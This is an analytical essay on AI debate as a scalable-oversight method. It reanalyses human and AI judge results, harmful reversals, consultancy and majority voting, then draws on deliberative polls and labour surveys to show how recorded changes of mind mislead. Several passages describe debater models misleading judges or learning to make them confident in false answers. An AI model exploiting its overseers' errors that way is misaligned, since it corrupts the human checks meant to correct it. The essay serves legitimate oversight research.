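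More judges would be better than more sessions per judge, but human judges are expensive. The researchers also tried AI judges, giving GPT-4o each human judge's age, politics, beliefs about COVID-19 and other details, and asking it to judge as that person. With debaters who also knew these details, the simulated judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the humans and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona.

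That may make them useful as overseers, but they can't substitute for the people they imitate. On the same debates, the simulated judges and their human counterparts gave the same verdict 66.1% of the time. Two judges with accuracies of 78.5% and 70.1% would agree on about 61% of claims even if their mistakes were unrelated. Knowing a person's background and beliefs therefore did little to help GPT-4o predict which debates that person would judge incorrectly.

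## The 2026 experiment that counted changes in both directions

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published an experiment with 507 judges. Each judge took part in a single session, unlike the judges in the COVID-19 experiment. The researchers also reported how many judges moved from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

### Questions that split people in half

The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and lab-grown models of embryos. For each topic, the researchers wrote two general statements, one true and one false, and ten pairs of specific statements, with one in each pair fitting each general statement. For supersonic aircraft, the general question was whether humans have built any. One specific question was whether, in the 1970s, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights (true) or funded exploratory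 research and then gave up on the idea (false). Someone who thinks no such aircraft exists will tend to pick the false statement. Across the human experiments, people's specific answers matched their general belief about 67% of the time.

The judges came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and were told not to look anything up. Each judge chose a general statement, then chose a specific one and rated their confidence. Debate judges then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with at most 100 words per turn, and answered the specific question again. Consultancy judges answered the same kinds of questions but chatted live with one copy, which argued for an assigned answer. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and it is well behind the strongest models of December 2026.

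The researchers aimed for equal numbers of judges with true and false general beliefs, so there were about as many right answers that debate could change to wrong ones as wrong answers it could correct. The judges in the New York experiment started with no opinion, so they had no initial answers for debate to change.

The debaters had no hidden story to quote. In one debate about supersonic flight, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The opponent argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who had never heard of Concorde had nothing to check either statement against. This may be one reason 42% of judges were still wrong after debate, compared with 12% in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where software verified the quotations.

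The researchers wrote the statements from sources such as NASA materials, but no domain experts checked them. An informed judge could dispute some of them, including one marked as true, that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs". If the researchers marked a statement wrongly, every change counted as a correction on that question is actually a harmful reversal, and vice versa.

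### From percentages to people

The published results give changes as percentages of each group. Multiplying by the group sizes turns them into people.

| Protocol | Judges | Stayed right | Harmful reversals | Corrections | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 34 | 4 | 19 | 35 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 23 | 18 | 16 | 23 |

Debate raised the number of right answers from 38 to 53, or from 41% to 58%. Consultancy lowered it from 41 to 39, or from 51% to 49%. Corrections were about equally common, at 21% of all judges in debate and 20% in consultancy. Debate did better mostly because it had fewer harmful reversals, at 4% of judges compared with 22% in consultancy. Debate's advantage among mainstream judges in the COVID-19 experiment also came mostly from fewer harmful reversals.

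For debate, the correction rate is 19/54, or 0.35, and the reversal rate is 4/38, or 0.11, so the break-even starting accuracy is about 77%. For consultancy, the rates are 16/39, or 0.41, and 18/41, or 0.44, so the break-even point is about 48%. If those rates held for other judges, debate would help any group that started below about 77% accuracy, while consultancy would help only groups that started below about 48%. However, debate's reversal rate is based on only four reversals. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 24%, and that uncertainty alone would put debate's break-even point anywhere from 89% down to 59%.

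The final verdicts alone support debate less strongly than the changes do. Debate judges finished nine percentage points more accurate than consultancy judges, a gap that chance would produce about 25% of the time with groups of this size. The gap in net change was 19 points, which chance would produce only about 3% of the time. But part of that larger gap exists because the debate judges started ten points lower. If they started lower by chance, some of their improvement would have happened anyway, and the change scores exaggerate debate's advantage.

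### Two more groups read a debate

Another 232 people read a debate and answered again before discussing the question, one group with other people and the other with two AI models. Until then, they had done the same things as the 92 judges in the main debate group, so their answers before the discussion are two more tests of debate. Carro and colleagues themselves combine the three groups when they study voting.

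| What followed the debate | Judges | Right before | Corrections | Harmful reversals | Right after | Correction rate | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92 | 38 | 19 | 4 | 53 | 35% | 11% |
| Discussion with people | 127 | 66 | 21 | 7 | 80 | 34% | 11% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 105 | 53 | 18 | 14 | 57 | 35% | 26% |
| All three groups | 324 | 157 | 58 | 25 | 190 | 35% | 16% |

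The pooled net gain is 33 judges out of 324, or about ten percentage points (95% confidence interval about 5 to 16), compared with the 16 points the researchers report for the main group. Chance would produce a split as uneven as 58 to 25 less than one time in a thousand. The evidence that debate helped is therefore stronger than in the main group alone, although the estimated benefit is smaller. The pooled break-even point is about 69%.

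About half of the gap between the main group's 16-point gain and the pooled sample's ten-point gain comes from the judges' initial accuracy. Only 41% of the main group began with the right answer, compared with 48% of the pooled sample, so the main group had more mistakes to correct. If 48% of the main group had begun with the right answer, and its correction and reversal rates had stayed the same, it would have gained 13 points. Almost all of the remaining gap comes from reversals in the group that went on to talk to AI models.

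It is hard to explain why that group had so many reversals. Its reversal rate was more than twice that of either other group. Chance would produce reversal rates at least this different about 4% of the time. The discussion cannot be the cause, because it had not yet begun. More guessing would have raised corrections as well as reversals, but the correction rates were nearly identical in all three groups.

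The groups may have contained different kinds of people. Judges who were going to talk to AI models were already more confident before the debate, with an average rating of 63, compared with 58 in the main group and 56 in the group that was going to talk to people. Average pay also differed, at about £17 an hour in the two debate groups with few reversals, £10.40 in the third debate group and £11.48 in consultancy. The researchers changed the pay during the study, partly to get people to turn up on time for live discussions. Lower hourly pay could also mean that people took longer, and a pattern across four groups could easily be a coincidence.

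Random assignment would have made such differences much less of a worry. The researchers say they randomly assigned judges to specific claims within a topic, but they don't say they randomly assigned them to debate or consultancy. The comparison between protocols depends on that second assignment, though the before-and-after changes within a group do not. The protocols also differed in more than the number of advisers, since debate judges read a fixed transcript and consultancy judges held a conversation.

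With all 324 debate judges included, debate beats consultancy by about ten points in final accuracy and 13 points in net change. Chance would produce either gap roughly one time in ten, mainly because there were only 80 consultancy judges. The difference in reversal rates, 16% in debate against 44% in consultancy, is much too large to be likely by chance. The experiment gives good evidence that consultancy led judges to abandon right answers more often, but only suggestive evidence that debate leaves judges more accurate overall.

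### Who gained most

Judges who held the false general belief gained more from debate than those who held the true one. The pooled sample also showed this difference, with gains of 16 and 6 points respectively. The pattern looks different when the results are expressed as rates.

| General belief | Judges | Right before | Right after | Corrections | Harmful reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 181 | 117 (65%) | 127 (70%) | 24 of 64 (38%) | 14 of 117 (12%) |
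| False | 143 | 40 (28%) | 63 (44%) | 34 of 103 (33%) | 11 of 40 (28%) |

Judges with the false general belief were no easier to correct when they were wrong, and they were more than twice as likely to abandon a right answer. They gained more only because they had more wrong answers at the start. If they had changed their answers at the same rates as the other judges, they would have gained 24 points instead of 16. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the larger room for improvement may explain part of the difference.

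A judge who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist but correctly says that the United States banned them may have guessed, so a debater might easily change that answer. Judges whose right answer fits their other beliefs seem harder to mislead. The break-even point is about 76% for judges with the true general belief and 55% for those with the false one, so a single figure from a mixed group probably underestimates how well debate would work on better-informed people.

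Most judges who held the false general belief were still wrong after the debate, although their average improvement was large. A developer who used only these judges' verdicts would reward the dishonest debater more often than the honest one.

### What consultancy's reversals mean

The consultancy judges may have changed their answers without being persuaded of anything. If all 80 had chosen both their first and second answers by tossing a coin, each cell of the before-and-after table would contain 20 judges on average. The actual numbers are 23, 18, 16 and 23, and coin tosses would produce results at least this uneven more than half the time.

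Judges who always adopted the consultant's answer would produce the same expected counts in the table as judges whom the consultant did not influence at all. Suppose the consultant argues for the right answer in half the sessions. About 40 judges begin wrong, and the half who meet a truthful consultant make 20 corrections. Another 40 begin right, and the half who meet a misleading consultant make 20 harmful reversals.

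Splitting the sessions by the side the consultant argued would distinguish judges who guess from judges who obey the consultant. Judges who guess are right half the time whichever side it takes, while judges who obey are always right when it argues for the truth and always wrong when it doesn't. The published results for human judges don't include this split, and overall accuracy can't replace it. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 post about their experiments with AI judges, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note that a one-sided consultancy can make a judge more likely to agree with the model it is judging, and that raw accuracy can then hide whether the judge errs by agreeing or by disagreeing.

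Two other results suggest that neither extreme is right. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 during consultancy, the largest rise in any of the single-judge conditions, which would be surprising if the judges were only guessing again. Judges with the true general belief were also about 23 points more accurate than the others before the consultancy and 24 points more accurate after it. If every judge had followed the consultant, that gap would have disappeared, because the consultant's side was unrelated to the judge's beliefs. Most likely, some judges kept their original view and many others followed the consultant.

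If the 92 debate judges had answered by coin toss, about 23 would have fallen in each cell of the table, but there were only four harmful reversals. Guessing adds equally to corrections and harmful reversals on average, so if it caused all four reversals, it probably caused only about four of the 19 corrections.

Guessing can still hide learning, because a judge who guesses correctly beforehand and then learns the answer counts as having stayed right. Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Adjusting for guessing and applying a statistical test*, modelled this for students who take the same multiple-choice test at the start and end of a course. In their model, everyone who doesn't know the answer guesses, and with two options the net change is half the true gain in knowledge. But the model doesn't fit these judges, many of whom held false beliefs and did worse than guessing. It calculates the share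 who knew the answer beforehand as twice the starting accuracy minus one, which gives minus 17% for the main debate group. Estimating how many recorded changes were real requires a model that allows for both mistaken beliefs and error.

### A different question afterwards

If a judge learns from a debate that supersonic passenger aircraft existed, that knowledge should help with other questions about them. In a test of this, 89 judges answered a question, read a debate about it, and then answered a different question on the same topic. For the second question in the supersonic example, judges had to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight (true) or a test flight that showed the technology could not work (false).

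The researchers report that 18 of these judges moved from wrong to right and 11 from right to wrong. These counts don't measure changes of mind, because each judge's two answers were to different questions. Suppose a judge's answer matches their general belief 67% of the time, independently on each question. Even without any debate or change of belief, 22% of judges (0.67 × 0.33) would be right on the first question and wrong on the second, and would appear in the table as harmful reversals. Another 22% would do the opposite and appear as corrections.

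The final accuracy of 58% is more informative, though it needs a comparison. The researchers find no significant difference from 50%. They also take its closeness to the main debate group's accuracy as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from −15 to +13 points, so the result is also consistent with a large loss of benefit.

Fifty per cent may be too high a baseline, because these judges might have scored lower on a new question without a debate. Across all the human groups, people with the true general belief answered about 65% of the specific questions correctly before any intervention, and people with the false one answered about 30% correctly. At those rates, a group with the same mix of beliefs as these 89 judges would score about 46%. The judges scored 58%, which is 12 points higher, and chance would produce a gap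 that large only about 2% of the time.

This recalculation supports the researchers' conclusion better than their own tests do, but it assumes that the second questions were as hard as the first and that the groups were otherwise alike. A control group that answered both questions without reading a debate would have shown whether both assumptions held. The debaters were also told to argue consistently from their general statement, so a debate about a 1970s ban was partly a debate about whether the aircraft existed. Debaters free to choose their own arguments might have produced less carry-over.

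### AI judges in place of people

Experimenters often use AI models instead of human judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used them as stand-ins for people throughout. The results for AI judges in the 2026 experiment show how risky this is. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85% to 79% (a change that was not quite significant), and lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true answer came first, but only 27% when it came second. Telling models to hold a false belief didn't make them behave like people who held one. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy with such an instruction fell from 13% to 8% after debates, while the accuracy of people with false beliefs in the main debate group rose from 20% to 44%.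 In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by contrast, models imitating particular people were more accurate than the people themselves. An experimenter who tested only AI judges could therefore have concluded that debate helps, does nothing or does harm, depending on the model and the prompt.

### Votes by judges who never met

The largest improvement in the experiment came from majority voting. After collecting the answers, the researchers formed 72 groups of three from judges who had read the same debate, and counted each group's majority answer. The majority was right in 31 groups (43%) before the debate and 45 (62.5%) after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 46% and 65%. The judges in each group had not voted together or known about each other.

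A majority vote exaggerates any change that crosses 50%. If each of three judges is right with probability *q*, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability:

*q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. The formula gives 0.44 when *q* is 0.46 and 0.63 when *q* is 0.59, so a 13-point improvement in individual judges becomes a 19-point improvement in their votes.

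The 216 judges in the groups made 43 corrections and 15 harmful reversals, a net gain of 13 points. The formula can therefore account for the whole improvement of 19 points without any extra benefit from combining judges. The grouped judges also happened to improve more than the other 108 judges in the pooled sample, who made 15 corrections and ten reversals, a net gain of only five points.

Voting after a debate can still be useful because it requires only extra judges, but its value depends on who they are. In half of the groups, most members held the false general belief, and those groups were right 42% of the time after the debate, compared with 83% for the other half.

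### Discussion and confidence

After giving their second answers, the 127 judges in one group discussed the question in online chat rooms of two to four judges. One of the researchers acted as a neutral coordinator and closed the discussion after three to ten minutes. The other 105 judges each discussed the question with two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 (both released in 2025), which argued for opposite answers. The researchers did not tell the judges whether they were talking to people or machines. Everyone then answered a third time.

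| Discussion with | Judges | Right before discussion | Corrections | Harmful reversals | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 127 | 80 | 6 | 7 | 79 |
| Two AI models | 105 | 57 | 9 | 6 | 60 |

Together, the discussions produced 15 corrections and 13 harmful reversals, a net gain of two judges out of 232. If the judges were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about four percentage points to a gain of about five. But judges in the same room influenced each other, so the true uncertainty is somewhat greater. Discussion may still have a small benefit, but a benefit as large as the ten-point gain from debate is unlikely.

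Only 12% of judges changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 26% during the debate, so the small net change was not the result of many changes in opposite directions cancelling out. Most judges had probably made up their minds before the discussion, and people who had all read the same transcript may have had little new to tell each other.

They nevertheless became more confident, on average rising from 66 to 71 in discussions with people and from 71 to 76 in discussions with AI models. As in consultancy, this came without any measurable gain in accuracy. An experimenter who judged progress by confidence would have counted the discussions as a success.

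Confidence also rose during debate, from 58 to 68 in the main group, but accuracy rose faster. The scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so some judges may have used 0 to mean a pure guess. Under either reading, the gap between average confidence and accuracy shrank during debate and grew during consultancy. If the ratings are probabilities, it went from 17 points to 10 in debate and from 6 to 25 in consultancy. If 0 means a guess, it went from 38 to 26 in debate and from 27 to 38 in consultancy.

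Judges who were more confident after a debate were also somewhat more likely to be right. In a sample that combined the main debate group with judges from the discussions, 61% of all answers were correct, compared with 75% of answers from judges who gave a confidence rating of at least 85. Keeping only those answers would mean discarding almost three-quarters of the judgements. That could be worthwhile for a developer who can leave many questions unlabelled, as long as the debaters have not learned to make judges confident in false answers.

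The researchers had some reason to expect more from discussion. They modelled their chat rooms partly on a 2018 experiment by Navajas and colleagues, in which one minute of conversation in small groups improved collective accuracy. Those groups estimated quantities, so people could combine their knowledge by settling on a number between their guesses, a kind of compromise that isn't possible between two opposing statements.

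## Deliberative polls: individual change behind the average

James Fishkin and his colleagues held the first deliberative poll in 1994. In these polls, political scientists ask the same people the same questions before and after organised discussion. They want to estimate what people would think if they knew more about the subject and had thought harder about it, whereas an ordinary opinion poll records what people think now, however little they know.

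The organisers of a deliberative poll survey a random sample and invite the respondents to an event, usually over a weekend. Everyone who accepts the invitation receives a briefing that sets out the arguments on each side. At the event, participants discuss the subject in small, randomly assigned groups with trained moderators, and question experts and politicians who disagree with each other. Then they answer the original questions again.

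Like debate judges, the participants hear both sides and answer questions before and after. But most questions ask for opinions on policy, such as whether to send fewer people to prison, which have no answer key. So the polls can show that people changed their minds after learning and thinking about a subject, but not that their new opinions were more accurate.

### A weekend on crime

In *Considered Opinions*, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell analyse the first deliberative poll, which was about crime in Britain. Interviewers questioned 869 people, and 301 of them travelled to Manchester for a weekend in April 1994. They received their expenses, £50 and a chance to appear on television. They spent five and a half hours in small groups, three hours questioning experts and two hours questioning members of parliament. Participants held much the same opinions as those who stayed at home, but knew slightly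 more about law and politics.

The average answer changed significantly on 35 of the 52 questions about crime and policy. Participants became less keen on prison and more protective of suspects' rights. Luskin and colleagues also measured gross change, the share of people whose answer changed in either direction. The table shows four of the questions, answered on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is strongest agreement.

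| Proposal | Average before | Average after | Changed answer | Changed sides completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send more offenders to prison | 3.68 | 3.19 | 65% | 12% |
| Send only dangerous criminals to prison | 3.07 | 3.44 | 62% | 29% |
| Use the death penalty for some crimes | 3.80 | 3.79 | 42% | 8% |
| End the presumption of innocence | 2.66 | 2.64 | 55% | 18% |

About 164 people changed their answers on the presumption of innocence, each by at least one point. Their moves up and down the scale almost cancelled out, leaving a net shift of about six points summed across the whole group. Someone who saw only the averages would have concluded that the weekend had no effect on this question.

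Luskin and colleagues count such changes as a success for the poll as an experiment, even when they cancel out. But some of the changes may be noise. Suppose nobody's opinion changes, but in each wave 10% of people tick the box one place too high and 10% one place too low. The errors cancel on average, so the mean stays the same. But only 66% of people give the same answer twice (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), and the other 34% appear to have changed their minds. About as many people changed their answers on the most stable question in Manchester, which was about teaching children right from wrong.

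Luskin and colleagues cite a finding that gives reason to take this possibility seriously. The political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same questions two years apart. The pattern was close to what would appear if a few people never changed their answers and the rest answered at random.

The paper's main evidence against random change is that participants learned relevant facts, and that the better-informed ones moved furthest. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50% to 80%, and the share who knew that it had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20% to 58%. Across seven factual questions, average accuracy rose from 52% to 62%. On four of five sets of policy questions, participants who got all seven facts right at the end had moved further in the group's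 overall direction than those who got none right, by 7 to 10% of the scale.

Random slips would not produce that pattern, so it is good evidence that some of the net change was real, but it doesn't show whether the changes that cancelled out were real too. Luskin and colleagues also had to measure knowledge at the end rather than knowledge gained, because people who start with nearly full marks have little room to improve. As a result, somebody who arrived well informed and learned nothing counts the same as somebody who learned a great deal to reach the same score.

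### What a control group adds

The Manchester poll had no control group. Luskin and colleagues think it implausible that news events caused the changes, and they point to a 1996 American poll that had comparison groups. Most of the changes in that poll remained after adjusting for those groups.

A control group surveyed twice shows how much answers change without the event. Its members see the same news, have the same chance to reconsider after the first survey, and also make mistakes in answering. If the groups are otherwise alike, subtracting the control group's average change from the participants' average change removes all three influences.

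*The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders, 2012) makes this comparison for Europolis, a three-day event near Brussels just before the 2009 European Parliament elections. The 348 participants, from across the European Union, discussed immigration and climate change. They answered questions four times: in April, on arrival, at the end of the event and in August. A control group of 729 people answered only in April and August. The table gives the average changes between those two months on scales from 0 to 10.

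| Attitude | Participants | Controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to immigration | +0.32 | +0.02 | 0.30 |
| Immigration is a serious problem | +0.62 | +0.01 | 0.61 |
| Fight climate change even at a cost to growth | +0.45 | +0.24 | 0.21 |
| Climate change is a serious problem | +0.73 | +0.13 | 0.60 |

On fighting climate change, people who had not attended shifted more than half as far as the participants did. Sanders's statistical model gives a larger effect of 0.37, mainly because it compares people with the same starting score. The participants had started higher, so regression to the mean would have tended to lower their scores. Carro and colleagues' experiment had the opposite problem, because the debate judges started lower than the consultancy judges.

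The extra waves also show when people moved. Participants' average score on fighting climate change rose from 5.87 in April to 6.29 on arrival and 6.65 at the end, then slipped to 6.32 in August. More than half of the rise happened before the first discussion. The briefing, the prospect of taking part, or the election campaign may have caused it. The controls can't settle this, because nobody surveyed them in May. A debate experiment can guard against this problem by taking the first answer after any background reading and immediately before the opening statements.

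Sanders also tested whether people who learned more changed more. Participants' scores on a knowledge quiz improved and the controls' scores hardly did. But a participant's improvement was not significantly related to their change on any of eight attitudes. The quality of the discussion, pressure to conform and the perceived usefulness of the experts were hardly better predictors. Sanders concludes that the event changed opinions but that none of these factors explains the change. This weakens the evidence from Manchester that learning drives opinion change.

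The two Europolis groups also differed somewhat. The organisers invited 600 people, and those who accepted were more interested in politics and better educated than the controls. Weighting the data to correct for this hardly changed the results, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as a greater willingness to reconsider.

With further survey waves, researchers can also see which effects last. In *America in One Room*, more than 500 American voters discussed five national issues. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, compares them with a control group surveyed before the event, after it and about a year later. Stanford CDDRL's summary of the study, *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, reports that the effects on policy opinions were short-lived while those on voting lasted.

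### Reshuffling without discussion

These comparisons concern averages, but *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) uses control groups to study how individuals change their views. Its main data come from two large online polls held with Meta, one in 2022 about virtual worlds and one in 2023 about generative AI. In both, the organisers randomly assigned people either to deliberate or only to answer the two surveys.

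Goyal and colleagues measure what they call opinion mixing. They take every pair of people and check whether the one who gave the higher answer before also gave the higher answer after. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that swapped:

τ = share kept − share swapped = 1 − 2 × share swapped

If everyone moves up the scale by the same amount, no pairs swap order and τ is 1. If the second answers are unrelated to the first, half the pairs swap on average and τ is 0. The last column of the table converts the median τ across all the opinion questions into a share of pairs.

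| Poll | Group | People | Median τ | Pairs that swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Deliberated | 6,342 | 0.248 | 38% |
| 2022 | Surveyed only | 6,101 | 0.296 | 35% |
| 2023 | Deliberated | 1,529 | 0.327 | 34% |
| 2023 | Surveyed only | 1,094 | 0.385 | 31% |

Deliberation increased the reshuffling on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of 44 in 2023, so the effect is consistent. It is also small. People who had only answered a survey twice showed more than nine-tenths as much reshuffling as people who had deliberated. (The method breaks ties at random, so some of these swaps involve two people who had given the same answer in one of the waves.)

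Noise is probably worse in these polls than in most debate experiments. The scale had eleven points, and few people are likely to have had settled views about rules for virtual worlds. A judge choosing between two statements about supersonic aircraft has fewer ways to give a slightly different answer. Still, the result is a reason not to attribute every recorded change to the debate. So far, none of the main experiments with human judges has included a group that answered twice without hearing any argument.

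Goyal and colleagues interpret the extra reshuffling as a possible sign that people reconsidered their views. That is plausible, but careless answers can also lower τ, and deliberation may affect how carefully people answer. In 2022 the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3% to 3.3% among those who deliberated, but only from 9.4% to 7.6% among controls. If people who had deliberated also answered the second survey more carefully, the comparison with the controls understates how many of them changed their minds.

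Control groups are also needed to judge whether deliberation brings people closer to agreement. In 2022, opinions became less spread out on 43 of the 71 questions among people who deliberated, but they did so on 69 questions in the control group, and usually by more. Being asked twice was enough to make people appear to converge, so the narrower spread among those who deliberated is not evidence that deliberation brought them together.

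### Persuasion at randomly assigned tables

A control group shows how much change to expect without discussion. Another approach uses random seating to separate the discussion's influence from errors in people's answers.

In June 2010 the organisation AmericaSpeaks brought nearly 3,000 people to town halls in 19 cities to discuss the US budget deficit. It seated them at random, typically ten to a table. Before and after the discussion, participants rated six ways of reducing the deficit, including taxing the rich and cutting defence. Researchers modelled each answer as the sum of three parts:

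answer = general left–right position + view on this particular topic + error

Only changes in the first two parts count as persuasion. The researchers can't observe the parts separately, but random seating lets them distinguish persuasion from error. A person is equally likely to tick the wrong box at a conservative table or a liberal one. If people with similar starting views end up further to the right at conservative tables than at liberal ones, their neighbours must have influenced them.

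For example, suppose half of the people at every table favour a tax rise before the discussion. Afterwards, support is 60% among those who sat with liberals and 40% among those who sat with conservatives. Slips and guesses alone would have left the two figures about equal, so the 20-point gap is an effect of who people sat with. A before-and-after comparison of the overall average would show no change, because it is still 50%.

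At the town halls, people moved towards the left–right position of the others at their table, whether they had started as liberals, moderates or conservatives. People at the same table also tended to change in the same direction on particular topics, beyond what their general politics could explain. Sitting with like-minded people did not make liberals especially liberal or conservatives especially conservative, so there was no sign that discussion drove people to extremes. Data from a 2007 event about health care in California showed the same results.

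In the Manchester poll, participants who began far from their group's average moved towards it. Either conformity or regression to the mean could produce this pattern, so measuring only movement towards the average can mislead. Luskin and colleagues separated each person's starting position from the group's and found that most of the effect was due to the person's own starting position. Moving somebody from the group with the lowest starting average to the group with the highest would have shifted their opinion by only about 4% of the scale.

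Studying what people said in the discussion has a different weakness, because something earlier could explain both their statements and their change of opinion. Goyal and colleagues used GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-4o (2024) to code 6,232 statements from a 2021 poll at American colleges. Opinion moved further towards a proposal in groups whose statements favoured it more, even among members who had not spoken on it. The link was stronger when speakers backed their points with examples. But the briefing could have won people over before they spoke. Random seating avoids this problem because the researchers recorded the views of everyone at the table before anybody spoke.

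The seating method detects only influences that differ between tables, so it would miss a video that persuaded everyone equally. It also estimates only how much people moved on average in response to their neighbours, so it can't show whether one person's recorded change was a slip.

Debate experimenters could use the same idea by running several debates on each question and assigning judges to them at random. If judges who read the same transcript tend to change their views in similar ways, and differently from judges who read another, the transcripts must have influenced them. Judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment already shared transcripts, so this would require little more than controlling which judges read which transcript.

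### People who do not notice that they have changed

Two experimental events in Finland show why researchers can't save money by asking people only once, at the end, whether they changed their minds. In 2006, 135 people spent a day discussing nuclear power, and in 2012, 207 people spent two days discussing immigration. Participants at both events answered policy questions before and after the discussions, and at the end they also said whether their position had changed.

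Just over a fifth of participants at each event agreed that it had. Their answers were only weakly related to the changes measured between the two waves.

| Event | Said their position had changed? | Questions on which they changed sides | Questions on which they became more extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (8 questions) | Yes | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Nuclear power (8 questions) | No | 1.8 | 3.2 |
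| Immigration (14 questions) | Yes | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Immigration (14 questions) | No | 1.9 | 4.4 |

People who said they had changed their views switched sides on about one more question than those who said they had not. But those who reported no change still switched sides on nearly two questions, on average, and moved further towards the extremes than those who reported a change. Perhaps they reported no change because they felt they had only confirmed what they already thought.

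Some of this apparent unawareness may be survey error. Someone who ticks the wrong box can appear to have switched sides, and is right to deny it later. The final question also asked about people's position on a whole subject, which can stay the same while their opinions on particular policies shift. For both reasons, the low correlations between reporting a change and switching sides (0.19 and 0.24) probably make people seem less aware of their own opinions than they are.

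Debate judges would probably notice a switch from "true" to "false" more often than the Finnish participants noticed a change on one of 14 items, since judges answer a single question and have less to remember. It is more worrying if a judge begins with a false answer and becomes surer of it. If judges resemble the Finnish participants, many in this position would report that nothing had changed. Recording each judge's credence before and after the debate would show the change.

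### When opposite changes cancel out

Even if researchers could count every real change perfectly, the changes that cancel out may not matter. Han, Fishkin and Luskin argue in *Deliberation and Net Attitude Change* that net change is more important for democracy, because if equal numbers of people move in each direction, the election result and the policy stay the same. They accept that people benefit from thinking their opinions through, but this does not affect what the country decides.

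In a review of 22 deliberative polls, net opinion change was significant much more often than not, although it varied by issue and setting. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* cites a similar count by Fishkin, in which 72% of 58 opinion measures changed significantly across nine national polls.

An Australian poll shows why net change matters. In 1999, two weeks before a referendum on replacing the Queen with a president chosen by parliament, 347 people spent a weekend discussing the proposal. Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues report in *Deliberation and Referendum Voting* that support among them rose from 57% to 73%. The country then rejected the proposal by 55% to 45%. If as many participants had changed their minds but equal numbers had switched each way, politicians would have learned nothing from the poll about how a better-informed public might vote.

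The argument applies to debate only when several judges answer the same question and a developer uses just the majority's answer, because one judge's correction then makes up for another's harmful reversal. The argument is much less convincing when judges answer different questions. Two voters who swap sides leave the same government in office, but a correction on one question doesn't repair a wrong verdict on another.

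Judges' answers also differ from political opinions because they can be correct or incorrect. Two poll participants who change their minds about the death penalty in opposite directions may both have thought carefully, but a judge who moves away from the correct answer has been misled.

The factual questions in deliberative polls have the same property, and they show how much individual change the totals can hide. At the start of the Manchester weekend, 85.0% of participants knew that British courts could not sentence a murderer to death. After two days on crime and punishment, 79.7% did. Luskin and colleagues publish gross change for opinions, but only totals for factual knowledge. Those totals imply that between about 16 and 61 people gave up the right answer, depending on how many others found it, which is a reversal rate of between 6% and 24%.

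In debate, a model may also learn to exploit judges' errors. Suppose 100 judges answer each of two questions, and debate raises the number of right answers from 40 to 70 on the first but lowers it from 70 to 40 on the second. The net change is zero, but the majority verdict is now right on the first question and wrong on the second. Offsetting changes have no further effect on a referendum because it happens only once. But a developer who trains debaters on judges' verdicts repeats the process many thousands of times, rewarding the arguments that misled judges on the second question as much as those that corrected them on the first.

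## Labour-force surveys: recorded changes that never happened

In the online polls held with Meta, people who only answered two surveys changed their answers almost as much as people who had deliberated. Some had presumably reconsidered, but others had probably chosen a different answer without changing their minds. Labour statisticians faced this problem decades earlier and found a way to estimate how many recorded changes never happened.

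The US Current Population Survey (CPS) is the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. It classifies each adult as employed, unemployed (without a job but looking for one) or outside the labour force (neither working nor looking). A household answers for four months, leaves the sample for eight and returns for four more. Three-quarters of one month's sample therefore appears again the next month, and statisticians can match the two interviews.

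Flaim and Hogue report in *Measuring labor force flows* that the official labour force shrank by about 1.2 million people between August and September 1984, while the matched interviews showed 5.0 million people joining it and nearly 6.5 million leaving.

The flows often contradicted the totals. For the year to December 1984, the flows implied that the labour force had shrunk by 3.7 million, while the published totals showed that it had grown by 2.2 million. Flaim and Hogue attributed this mainly to differences between the people whose interviews could be matched and the full sample, but also to mistaken answers, which inflate the flows. The government stopped publishing the flows in 1953, largely because of such contradictions, and did not resume until 1982.

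### Why the totals look fine

Abowd and Zellner (1985), in *Estimating Gross Labor-Force Flows*, point out that an error and its later correction both count as transitions. Suppose that, out of 1,000 people, interviewers wrongly record 20 workers as unemployed and 20 unemployed people as working. The totals are still right. The next month, the interviewers record those 40 people correctly but make the same mistakes about 40 others, so the totals are right again. The matched records now show 80 changes of status, 40 from corrections and 40 from new errors, although nobody's situation has changed.

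### Asking again about the same week

Finding out how many transitions were false required measuring the survey's errors. As a quality check, the Census Bureau reinterviewed 5.6% of CPS respondents about a week after the first interview. Interviewers asked about the same week both times, so a respondent's true status could not have changed, and any difference between the two answers meant that at least one was wrong.

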